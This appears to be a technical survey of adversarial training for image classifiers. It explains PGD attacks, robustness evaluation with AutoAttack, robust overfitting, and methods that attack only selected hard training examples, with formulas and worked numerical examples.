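# Adversarial training on selected hard examples compared with training on all examples

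## Adversarial examples, full adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to manipulated inputs by training it on such inputs. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to a class such as "horse" or "truck". Some developers of language models now use the same idea in safety training, where the manipulated input is a prompt. The standard version attacks every training example on every pass through the data, which takes a lot of computation, and the resulting model usually does somewhat worse on ordinary inputs. These drawbacks raise the question of whether a model could train only on the attacked examples it gets wrong, or handles badly, and become just as resistant.

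### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a set limit, to make a model err. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel. A digital photograph stores a pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The typical limit for small images is 8/255, which means the attacker can raise or lower each number by at most 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers write the limit as ε (epsilon) and call it an ℓ∞ bound, meaning that it limits the size of the largest change but not the number of pixels changed.

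People mostly do not notice alterations of this size, but they sharply reduce the accuracy of undefended models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network for comparison, which correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images and 0.0% of attacked ones. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, which most of this research uses.

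Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, show a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly labelled "horse". After an attack within the 8/255 limit, their best model misclassifies the picture, and human viewers no longer see a horse in it either. This example is extreme because the attack had to fool a heavily defended network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool defended networks also fooled people more easily.

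### The min-max objective

Full adversarial training pursues a goal with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image from the data D, y its correct label, f the model with adjustable weights θ, and δ the alteration. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

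In the inner maximization, the attacker holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change that makes the loss on one image as large as possible. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses, which is the outer minimization. A model that does well on this objective correctly classifies the photograph and every image within ε of it.

In practice the two halves alternate. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current model, then updates the weights on the altered images. An alteration that fooled an earlier version of the model may no longer work, so the program has to generate new adversarial examples on every pass rather than reuse stored ones.

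### Projected gradient descent

Nobody knows how to solve the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so training relies on an approximation. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for every colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. One large step is crude, because the gradient describes the loss reliably only near the point where the program computed it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps instead and recomputes the gradient each time:

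$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a random alteration within the limit.
2. Run the model on the altered image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every colour value.
4. Move each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
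5. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection, written Π.
6. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Suppose a red value of 120 starts at 123 after the random alteration, and α is 2/255. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the next step lowers the value to 126. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, which is more than enough to cross the permitted range of 16. Ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255 are the usual settings on CIFAR-10, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still uses them.

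Bartoldson and colleagues measure training compute in units of one forward pass, which is a single run of the model on an image. An ordinary training step takes three units, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass that computes the weight updates. Each PGD step takes two units, because its backward pass stops at the image and needs less compute, so ten steps take 20. Their version also runs the model once on the unaltered image to guide the attack, which adds one unit. The learning step that follows takes six units because their loss function uses both the unaltered and the attacked image. The total is 27 units, nine times the compute of an ordinary training step.

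Building the attack takes 21 of those 27 units. An unattacked example takes about 3 units, so attacking only half the examples would reduce the average to about 15, provided that choosing which half adds nothing.

### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it means little unless it is reported with the attack and the perturbation limit. For example, a baseline network used by Huang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 88.38% at a limit of 2/255 and 67.31% at 8/255.

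Clean accuracy tends to fall as robust accuracy rises. An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that correlates with the label, including faint textures that help on unaltered photographs. A shift of 8 in each colour value can erase or reverse a faint pattern, so the min-max objective penalises reliance on it, and the model loses whatever the pattern contributed to clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, which found that the trade-off is inherent and that better training therefore cannot remove it.

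Bunzel also used the models on RobustBench to measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, including only those with a published figure for ordinary training of exactly the same network. The average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of equally small images. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of full-size photographs and was tested with a stricter limit of 4/255 on the attacker.

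Trainers can choose how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. A popular loss function called TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the unaltered and attacked versions. A weight β sets the size of the penalty. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with β from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β at 3 and was down to 70.69% at 6, so raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both.

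A better training recipe can raise both clean and robust accuracy. When Huang and colleagues added a training signal taken from an image-generating model, one network's clean accuracy rose from 84.62% to 89.18% and its robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. A method that attacks fewer examples may well gain clean accuracy only by giving up robust accuracy, so both must be measured to tell whether it improves on the usual trade-off.

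### Why a PGD score can flatter

Robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that this one missed. PGD follows the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient uninformative will defeat PGD without removing the adversarial examples. According to Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, most proposed defences worked this way and failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

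AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the usual remedy. It runs four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands them all. As *LipShiFT* (2025) describes them, two are versions of PGD that need no hand-set step size. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maises a loss (DLR) based on the gap between the model's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class. The third, FAB-T, searches for the smallest alteration to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, the Square attack, only queries the model and uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient does not protect against it.

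PGD overstates robustness by different amounts for different models. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network, trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training, that scored 51.31% under fifty-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues put the usual difference at about one point for their forty-step PGD test, which used a loss other than cross-entropy. Because the gap varies, PGD scores can't be corrected by a fixed amount, and a lead of two or three points measured only with PGD is weak evidence of greater robustness.

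AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, though less often. RobustBench lists the MeanSparse defence at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be the highest score on its CIFAR-10 table, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%. An older defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under two of AutoAttack's own attacks, cross-entropy PGD and the Square attack with 30 restarts. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy.

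### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test data often falls while accuracy on the attacked training data keeps rising. Rice and colleagues described this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Clean accuracy stays stable, as Huang and colleagues note, so anyone who tracks only clean accuracy will miss the decline. Liu and colleagues say that ordinary training shows no such drop. They attribute the drop to training the model to fit the hardest examples, but other researchers dispute this explanation.

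The common remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that had the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples* (2024), Losch, Omran and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a tenth of their validation images each time they lowered the learning rate, kept the best version, and computed the final score on the other nine tenths. Other groups check every epoch (one pass through the training data) with PGD, which takes less compute. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping and tested the last saved version. This choice can change the result of a comparison between two training methods, because a method that only reduces overfitting will look better at the last epoch but may have no advantage at the best one.

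### Datasets and the current level

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the most common datasets because adversarial training on them takes a manageable amount of compute. Full ImageNet takes much more, so some researchers use a subset. Losch and colleagues chose 200 of its classes, leaving out near-duplicates such as similar breeds of dog, to keep repeated runs manageable. Their main experiments also use a different kind of limit, the ℓ2 bound, which caps the overall size of the alteration but lets a few pixels change a lot. Scores under the two kinds of bound are not comparable.

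The model from Wu and colleagues has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. It is not on RobustBench, where the network from Bartoldson and colleagues leads with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed that network first. Both models are large and were trained on huge numbers of images generated by other models.

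| Model on CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, from RobustBench | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues' 2018 method, from RobustBench | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Later full adversarial training, from Huang and colleagues | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| Same approach with synthetic data, from Huang and colleagues | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
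| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | up to 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Studies of example selection usually report scores much lower in this range. Liu and colleagues and Losch and colleagues both worked largely with ResNet-18, a far smaller network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% on that network using a fast method that replaces the ten-step attack with one that needs much less computation. A score near 50% is respectable for ResNet-18, and the gap from 75% mostly reflects network size and data.

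The natural ceiling for robust accuracy is below 100%. Three members of Bartoldson's team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the remaining images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set is about 90%. Three people are a small sample, but the team also projected a limit close to 90% from its training runs. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, the best known robust accuracy is only 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%.

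All the defended models in the table were trained on attacked versions of every image, including images the model already classifies correctly under attack. Losch and colleagues question whether that is necessary, and saving computation is only part of their reason. If a model learns resistance separately for each class, it needs training on attacked images from every class, but if resistance is more general, attacking part of the data should protect the rest. If an example does not need to be attacked, the model may not need to train on it at all.

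## What counts as a hard example, and what happens to the rest

Attacking only part of the training data requires deciding how to score the examples, how to use the scores to select some, and what to do with the rest. Published methods combine these choices in many ways, and nearly all of them could be called "hard-example selection". Two such methods may attack entirely different images, or attack the same images and treat the rest in opposite ways.

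### Scores from one run of the model

The crudest score is whether the model gets the example right. A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and answers with the class that has the highest. It misclassifies an example when the logit of some wrong class exceeds that of the correct one. The margin measures the gap:

$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

Here f_y(x) is the logit of the correct class y, and the second term is the highest logit among the other classes. The margin is positive when the model is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) uses the margin to choose which images to attack.

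Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on, works with probabilities instead. The softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities p that add up to 1, and the loss is

$$\ell(x) = -\log p_y(x)$$

Predictive entropy uses the same probabilities without looking at the label:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes and close to zero when one class has nearly all of it. A confident mistake therefore has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer.

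Suppose a batch contains eight examples from a problem with only two classes. The margin then determines the other scores exactly.

| Margin | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| +2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| +1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| +0.6 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| +0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.48 |
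| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.19 |

Cross-entropy ranks the eight examples in the same order as the margin, with the −3.0 example hardest. Entropy ranks the +0.1 and −0.3 examples hardest, and it ranks the −3.0 example, the worst mistake in the batch, as easier than the correctly classified +2.5 example. With more than two classes, cross-entropy and the margin can also rank examples differently, because the margin depends only on the strongest rival class and cross-entropy depends on all of them.

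These differences sometimes matter little in practice. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses signed prediction variance, the variance of the class probabilities with a minus sign if the model's answer is wrong, but found that cross-entropy worked about as well. Losch and colleagues, who select by entropy, tried signed variance on CIFAR-100. With 5,000 of the 50,000 training images attacked, robust accuracy was 21.0% with entropy and 22.3% with signed variance. With 25,000 attacked, it was 38.0% and 38.1%. Entropy may do so well here because Losch and colleagues compute it with an ordinarily trained network, which ends up fitting nearly all of its training images and so makes few confident mistakes on them.

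### Scores that need an attack

A trainer can also compute any of these scores on the attacked version of the image. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) define a margin as p_y, the probability of the correct class, minus the highest other probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1. They compute it on either the unaltered image or the attacked one. A third version measures how far the attack lowers p_y.

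Another score is the number of attack steps needed to cause an error. The method in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), known as GAIRAT, runs PGD and records the first step at which the model is wrong:

$$\kappa(x) = \min\{\,t : \text{the model misclassifies } x^{(t)}\,\}$$

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps. If the model misclassifies the unaltered image, κ is 0. If the image survives the whole attack, κ takes the maximum value K, typically 10. The idea is that an image far from the decision boundary takes more steps to push across it.

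Wang, Liu and colleagues found two faults with this count of attack steps. It has only a few possible values, and the images at the maximum include both safe ones and vulnerable ones that the attack failed to break. It also depends on how well the attack runs. In one case, ordinary PGD stalled at about the 14th step and had not succeeded after 50, so the image looked very robust, but a version with momentum and a better choice of step size broke it at the 15th step. Their own measure, the margin on the attacked image, is less coarse, but it would still misjudge an image on which the attack stalled.

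The last score needs a whole training run. Liu and colleagues record the loss on the attacked version of each image at every epoch, average it to get L̄(x), and convert the averages into ranks:

$$d(x) = P\big(\bar L(x) < \bar L(\tilde x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

where x̃ is an image drawn at random from the same training set. In words, d(x) is the share of images with a higher average loss, counting ties as half. It is close to 0 for the hardest image and close to 1 for the easiest. Liu and colleagues report that the ranking hardly changes with the network's design or the length of training, and they treat it as a property of the image under a given attack. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images by this measure are ambiguous or carry the wrong label, so a high loss can reflect an error in the data.

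Scoring examples after the attack doesn't reduce the compute used for the attack. Scoring an unaltered image takes one forward pass, while ten PGD steps take as much compute as 20 passes. In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023) attack every image, compute the cross-entropy, and update the weights using only the examples with the highest loss. This skips only part of the backward pass. With half of each batch selected, 200 epochs took 19,771 seconds instead of 20,200, a 2% reduction.

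Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) timed the same method at a selection fraction of 30% in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. It was slower than full adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (24.0 minutes against 18.7) and on a reduced version of ImageNet (251 against 230). It was faster on CIFAR-100 (23.7 minutes against 36.6), but that comparison is doubtful because full adversarial training took about twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, even though the two datasets have the same number of training images of the same size. The selective method took about the same time on both.

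### Scores fixed beforehand and scores from the current model

Losch and colleagues fix each image's score before adversarial training begins. They train an ordinary classifier, save a copy at every epoch, and average the entropy of the copies' predictions for each image. The selected images stay the same throughout adversarial training, so the final model is never trained on attacked versions of the others. They need this to test whether resistance to attacks spreads to those other images.

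Ye and colleagues instead score each batch with the current model. An image that the model handles well at one point in training may get a low margin later, so over a long run the trainer may attack most of the dataset at some point. In this kind of method, a selection fraction of 25% means a quarter of each batch, which is a weaker restriction than a fixed quarter of the dataset.

Scores from the current model are also unreliable early in training, when the model has learned little. Ye and colleagues therefore select examples at random for the first two epochs, and GAIRAT can start by weighting all examples equally. Fixed scores avoid this problem but require a preliminary run. Losch and colleagues use an ordinary training run, which adds little to the total compute. The ranking by Liu and colleagues requires a complete adversarial training run, so it is useful for studying hard examples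 but would not reduce compute.

### Three selection rules

Given a score, the trainer can select only the misclassified examples, every example below a fixed threshold, or a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. If the score is a loss or an entropy, high values mean hard examples, so the trainer selects the highest scores instead. Selecting misclassified examples is the same as using a margin threshold of zero. Some methods select a fixed fraction of examples nearest the decision boundary, on either side.

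The table shows the results of applying these rules to the eight margins above, before and after adding 1.0 to each, as might happen when the model improves.

| Rule | Selected at first | Selected after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | −0.3, −1.5, −3.0 | −0.5, −2.0 |
| Margin below 1 | +0.6, +0.1, −0.3, −1.5, −3.0 | +0.7, −0.5, −2.0 |
| Lowest quarter | −1.5, −3.0 | −0.5, −2.0 |
| Two nearest the boundary | +0.1, −0.3 | +0.7, −0.5 |

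At first, "lowest quarter" selects the two worst mistakes among the eight examples, while "two nearest the boundary" selects two close calls, so the two selections don't overlap.

After every margin rises by 1.0, the number of misclassified examples falls from three to two, and the number with a margin below 1 falls from five to three. A fixed threshold therefore selects fewer images to attack as training succeeds, which saves more compute. The lowest quarter still contains the same two examples, because the order of the margins has not changed. A fixed fraction makes the amount of compute predictable, but it selects as many images from a batch the model classifies well as from one it classifies badly. Mendonça and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the fraction shrinks from epoch to epoch according to the model's accuracy.

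Another weakness of fixed thresholds is that they depend on the scale of the logits. If every logit doubles, the model gives the same answers and the same attacks succeed, but every margin doubles too. The example at +0.6 moves to +1.2, and the rule "margin below 1" no longer selects it. The same threshold may therefore be much stricter on one network than on another, whereas doubling the logits doesn't change how examples rank by margin.

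Ye and colleagues select examples at random, with probability proportional to 1 divided by the absolute value of the margin, so those nearest the boundary are the most likely to be chosen. In the original batch of eight, the +0.1 example would have a 57% chance of being chosen on the first draw and the −0.3 example 19%. The −3.0 example would rarely be attacked, even though it has the lowest margin in the batch. Its chance on the first draw would be 1.9%, slightly less than the 2.3% for the comfortably correct example at +2.5.

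Hua and colleagues use both a threshold and a fraction to sort examples into three groups: those the model gets wrong without an attack, those it gets right only without an attack (boundary examples), and those it gets right even under attack (robust examples). Any example with a negative score is misclassified. Separating boundary from robust examples exactly would require attacking every example, so they estimate the split from the model's recent robust accuracy. If that is 25%, they treat roughly the highest-scoring quarter of the batch as robust. In the batch of eight, the examples scoring +4.0 and +2.5 would count as robust, and those scoring +1.2, +0.6 and +0.1 as boundary examples.

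### What happens to the examples not selected

Suppose the trainer has eight images and selects the five with margins below 1. In selective adversarial training, the model learns from attacked versions of those five and unaltered versions of the other three. In hard-only training, it learns only from the five attacked images. With reweighting, it learns from attacked versions of all eight, but the three easy ones count for less.

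These methods therefore take different amounts of compute. In the units used earlier, an ordinary training step takes 3 per image and ten PGD steps take 20, so full adversarial training on eight images takes 184. Selective adversarial training takes 132, including one unit per image for the score. Hard-only training takes 123 if the scores come from the unaltered images, and 178 if they are computed after the attack. Reweighting takes the full 184, so it can only help by producing a better model.

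Losch and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Asante and colleagues all train on the unselected images unaltered, but their methods differ in how they weight the selected and unselected images. By default, Losch and colleagues give each image the same weight, attacked or not. Ye and colleagues average the attacked loss over the selected images alone, so with a quarter of the batch selected, each attacked image counts four times as much as it would in an average over the whole batch. They also add an ordinary loss on all the images, including the selected ones. Differences in loss weights are therefore part of any comparison between these methods.

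Liu and colleagues train on only the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, and leave the rest out permanently. Mendonça and colleagues leave unselected images out of a single update, so an image dropped in one epoch can return in the next. Their batches also contain two copies of each image, one attacked and one unaltered, and they select from all the copies together. An update may therefore use both copies of one image and neither copy of another.

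Hard examples can seem more or less useful depending on what is done with the rest. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training on the hardest 10,000 images alone failed, while Losch and colleagues found that attacking the hardest images first worked better than attacking the easiest first. The two teams used different scores and attack limits, but they also trained their models on very different data. Losch and colleagues' networks still learned from every easy image, unaltered.

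Reweighting looks like the gentlest of the three, but the weights can be extreme. GAIRAT multiplies the loss on each attacked image by

$$w(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa(x)/K)\big)\Big)$$

and then rescales the weights within the batch. With λ at 0 and K at 10, an image that the model gets wrong before any attack has a weight of almost exactly 1, one that falls at the fifth step has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has about 0.00005. The last image is still in the batch, but it has practically no effect on the model. Raising λ makes the weights more equal, and in the limit the method becomes full adversarial training. Wang, Liu and colleagues use a similar curve with an explicit threshold β:

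$$w(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma\,(PM(x) - \beta)\big)$$

PM is their probability margin and γ sets how steeply the weight falls around β. They call this a "softened" form of selection. With a very large γ, it becomes a sharp cut-off, which is the same as training only on hard examples.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) proposes MART, which changes the weight of only one part of the loss. Every image contributes a loss on its attacked version. MART adds the same kind of penalty as TRADES, multiplied by 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the model gives the correct class on the unaltered image. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the penalty's overall multiplier as 6, following the original work. The penalty then has a weight of 0.6 for an image whose correct class has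 a probability of 0.9, and 5.4 for an image where that probability is 0.1.

MART thus puts the most emphasis on examples that the model already gets wrong. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, use the most attack steps on boundary examples, fewer on robust ones and the fewest on misclassified ones, because they see no need to make an image harder when the model already fails on it. An earlier method called MMA, as Wang, Zou and colleagues describe it, trains on misclassified images without attacking them at all.

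### Instability near a confident answer

A score on the unaltered image measures the model's output only for that image, but an attacker can change the image in any way within the limit. Asante and colleagues object that the margin, cross-entropy and entropy can all make an image look safe even when a small change to it would sharply change the model's output.

They support this with a theorem about the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply the output can change near a point:

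$$L_{x_0}(r) = \sup_{a \neq b}\frac{\|f(a)-f(b)\|}{\|a-b\|}$$

where a and b range over all inputs within distance r of x₀. The theorem states that for any required margin, however large, any loss above zero, however small, and any steepness, there is a classifier and an input x₀ whose margin exceeds the first, whose loss is below the second and whose local Lipschitz constant exceeds the third.

The proof constructs such a classifier. It has two classes, and x₀ belongs to the first. Choose a direction u of length 1 and set the logits to

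$$f_1(z) = A - n\,\langle z - x_0,\,u\rangle, \qquad f_2(z) = 0$$

At x₀ the inner product is zero, so the margin is A and the loss is log(1 + e^(−A)), which approaches zero as A grows. Moving a distance t in the direction u lowers the first logit by nt, so the steepness is n. A and n are independent, and both can be arbitrarily large. If A is 10 and n is 1,000, the loss is below 0.0001, but moving 0.01 in the direction u reaches the decision boundary.

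An image's vulnerability depends on the ratio of margin to steepness, not on steepness alone. With A at 10,000 and n still at 1,000, the conditions of the theorem still hold, but the boundary is 10 units away. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites a result that a classifier with margin q(x) withstands any alteration of overall size up to q(x)/L, where L bounds the steepness. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) likewise derives a safe radius from the ratio of the margin to the local Lipschitz constant.

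The construction is also a weak argument against ranking by margin. Its classifier is linear, so an input's distance to the boundary is the size of its margin divided by n. Among correctly classified inputs, those with the lowest margins are therefore nearest the boundary. The local Lipschitz constant is n at every input, so it can't be used to rank them. A fixed margin threshold could fail badly on such a classifier, but selecting a fixed fraction of examples, lowest margins first, would pick the correctly classified ones nearest the boundary.

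Asante and colleagues propose a local-stability score that compares the logits for an image x with those for a modified copy x̃:

$$\mathrm{ALS}(x) = \frac{\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2+\eta}$$

The small constant η prevents division by zero. The copy comes from data augmentation, which changes the picture without changing its class, for example by flipping it, shifting it or erasing part of it. Computing the score requires no attack, only running the model on both versions. The trainer attacks the images with the highest scores, usually 20% or 30% of each batch, and trains on the rest unaltered.

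A second theorem states that this score can never exceed the local Lipschitz constant, so a high score proves that there is a steep slope nearby. The proof assumes that the modified copy lies within the neighbourhood. Flipping a photograph usually changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the guarantee will often apply only to a neighbourhood much larger than the attacker's. A low score doesn't prove that the slope is gentle, because the copy tests one direction and the attacker can choose the worst. In the linear classifier above, a modification at right angles to u would give a score of zero however large n was. An image far from the boundary can also have a high score, because the formula leaves out the margin.

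Asante and colleagues report higher robust accuracy with this score than with margin-based selection. Their result comes from trained networks, and the theorem does not predict it. The theorem shows that a misleading classifier can exist, but not whether training ever produces one or how many images it would affect. Adversarial training in particular discourages sharp changes close to the training images.

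In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably the logit margin ranks images by their distance from the decision boundary. They used 10,000 test images and a range of adversarially trained networks, mostly from RobustBench, and estimated each distance as the size of the smallest successful alteration that the FAB attack found. In most of the networks, the ranking by margin closely matched the ranking by distance, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. At 0.86, ignoring ties, the image with the larger margin is also farther from the boundary in about 93% of pairs.

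Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had much weaker correlations, and their margins were a poor guide to which images an attacker could get misclassified. Both were trained with methods that explicitly try to increase the distance to the boundary, one of them MMA. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the training method can weaken the link between margin and distance. Ngnawé and colleagues also measured finished networks on test images, whereas selection during training uses scores from a network that is still changing, on images it is still learning.

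## The argument that a model learns most from its mistakes

The usual case for training on hard examples rests on three claims.

1. Examples that the model already handles well produce small gradients, so they hardly change it.
2. The examples near the decision boundary determine where the boundary runs.
3. Misclassified examples have the largest effect on final robust accuracy.

If all three claims hold, training should focus on the hard examples. Each claim is partly true, but they don't all support choosing the same examples.

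### How much easy examples contribute

Deep networks spend most of their training computation on examples that they already handle properly and could ignore, according to Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*. The reason lies in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Writing out the softmax gives

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -f_y + \log\sum_k e^{f_k}$$

where f_k is the logit for class k and p_y is the probability of the correct class. In the derivative with respect to f_y, the first term contributes −1. The second contributes e^(f_y) divided by the sum, which is p_y itself. So

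$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq y)$$

The gradient on the correct class is negative, so a training step pushes that logit up, and the push weakens as p_y approaches 1.

Suppose a batch has 60 easy examples with p_y at 0.8 and 40 hard ones with p_y at 0.2. Each easy example has a gradient of size 0.2 and each hard one 0.8, so a hard example counts four times as much as an easy one. The gradient sizes add up to 12 for the easy examples and 32 for the hard ones, so dropping the easy examples would discard 27% of the total.

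In adversarial training, p_y is the probability on the attacked image. An image whose probability falls from 0.98 to 0.40 under attack therefore has a gradient of size 0.60, not 0.02.

Training changes the weights, whose gradients also depend on the input. For a linear classifier, *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) shows that the gradient on the weights of class j is the logit gradient above multiplied by the input x, so inputs with larger values have more effect. For deep networks, Katharopoulos and Fleuret derive an upper bound on the size of the weight gradient that is proportional to the gradient at the last layer. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) show that removing an example with a small gradient from the batch has little effect on the progress on any other example over one training step, because the change is at most a constant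 times the size of the removed example's gradient.

Examples with large gradients don't necessarily change the model much, as Paul and colleagues point out, because their gradients can cancel. Two nearly identical photographs, one labelled "cat" and the other "dog", may both have large gradients that pull the model in opposite directions. So the easy examples' share of the actual update could be well above or below 27%.

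Katharopoulos and Fleuret speed up ordinary training by drawing examples with probability proportional to an estimate of their gradient size, then weighting each one by the inverse of that probability. In the batch above, a hard example would be four times as likely to be drawn but would count a quarter as much. The weighting keeps the average update the same, and the sampling makes individual updates less noisy. For a fixed training time, this lowered test error by 5% to 17% in relative terms. A rule that never selects easy examples can't use this weighting, because their probability is zero and the weight would require dividing by it. Such a rule therefore trains the model towards a different objective.

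An example with a small gradient now also might not stay easy if the trainer dropped it. The model may handle it well only because it keeps training on it and on others like it. Paul and colleagues describe earlier work by Toneva and colleagues on "forgetting events", in which a model starts to misclassify a training example it previously got right. In ordinary training, Toneva and colleagues could leave out many of the rarely forgotten examples without losing accuracy. Paul and colleagues likewise removed the easiest half of CIFAR-10 without harm. When they removed much more, accuracy dropped sharply, probably because whole kinds of image had disappeared from the training set.

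Giving easy examples less weight seems to do more harm in adversarial training than in standard training. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) examined several methods that do this. The margins of the easy training images shrank towards zero, while those of the hard images did not grow. The easy images had been easy partly because ordinary adversarial training kept giving them full weight.

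### The examples near the boundary

The claim about the decision boundary comes from support-vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two classes. For example, if class A has points at −5 and −1 on a line and class B has points at 2 and 9, the gap runs from −1 to 2 and the boundary is at 0.5. Deleting the points at −5 and 9 doesn't move the boundary, but deleting the point at −1 moves it to −1.5. The points at −1 and 2, called the support vectors, alone determine the boundary.

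Neural networks behave somewhat like this. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that sampling by gradient size increasingly favours examples along the class boundaries. Kanai and colleagues found that, after full adversarial training, the margins of the training images form two clusters, one well above zero and one near zero. But the gradient of cross-entropy is never exactly zero, so even examples far from the boundary keep some influence on a network.

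The support vectors are also the points nearest the final boundary, but a trainer selecting examples partway through training has only the current boundary. Suppose the boundary in the example is still at −3. The two nearest points are then −5 and −1, so a rule that selects the two nearest points would leave out the support vector at 2.

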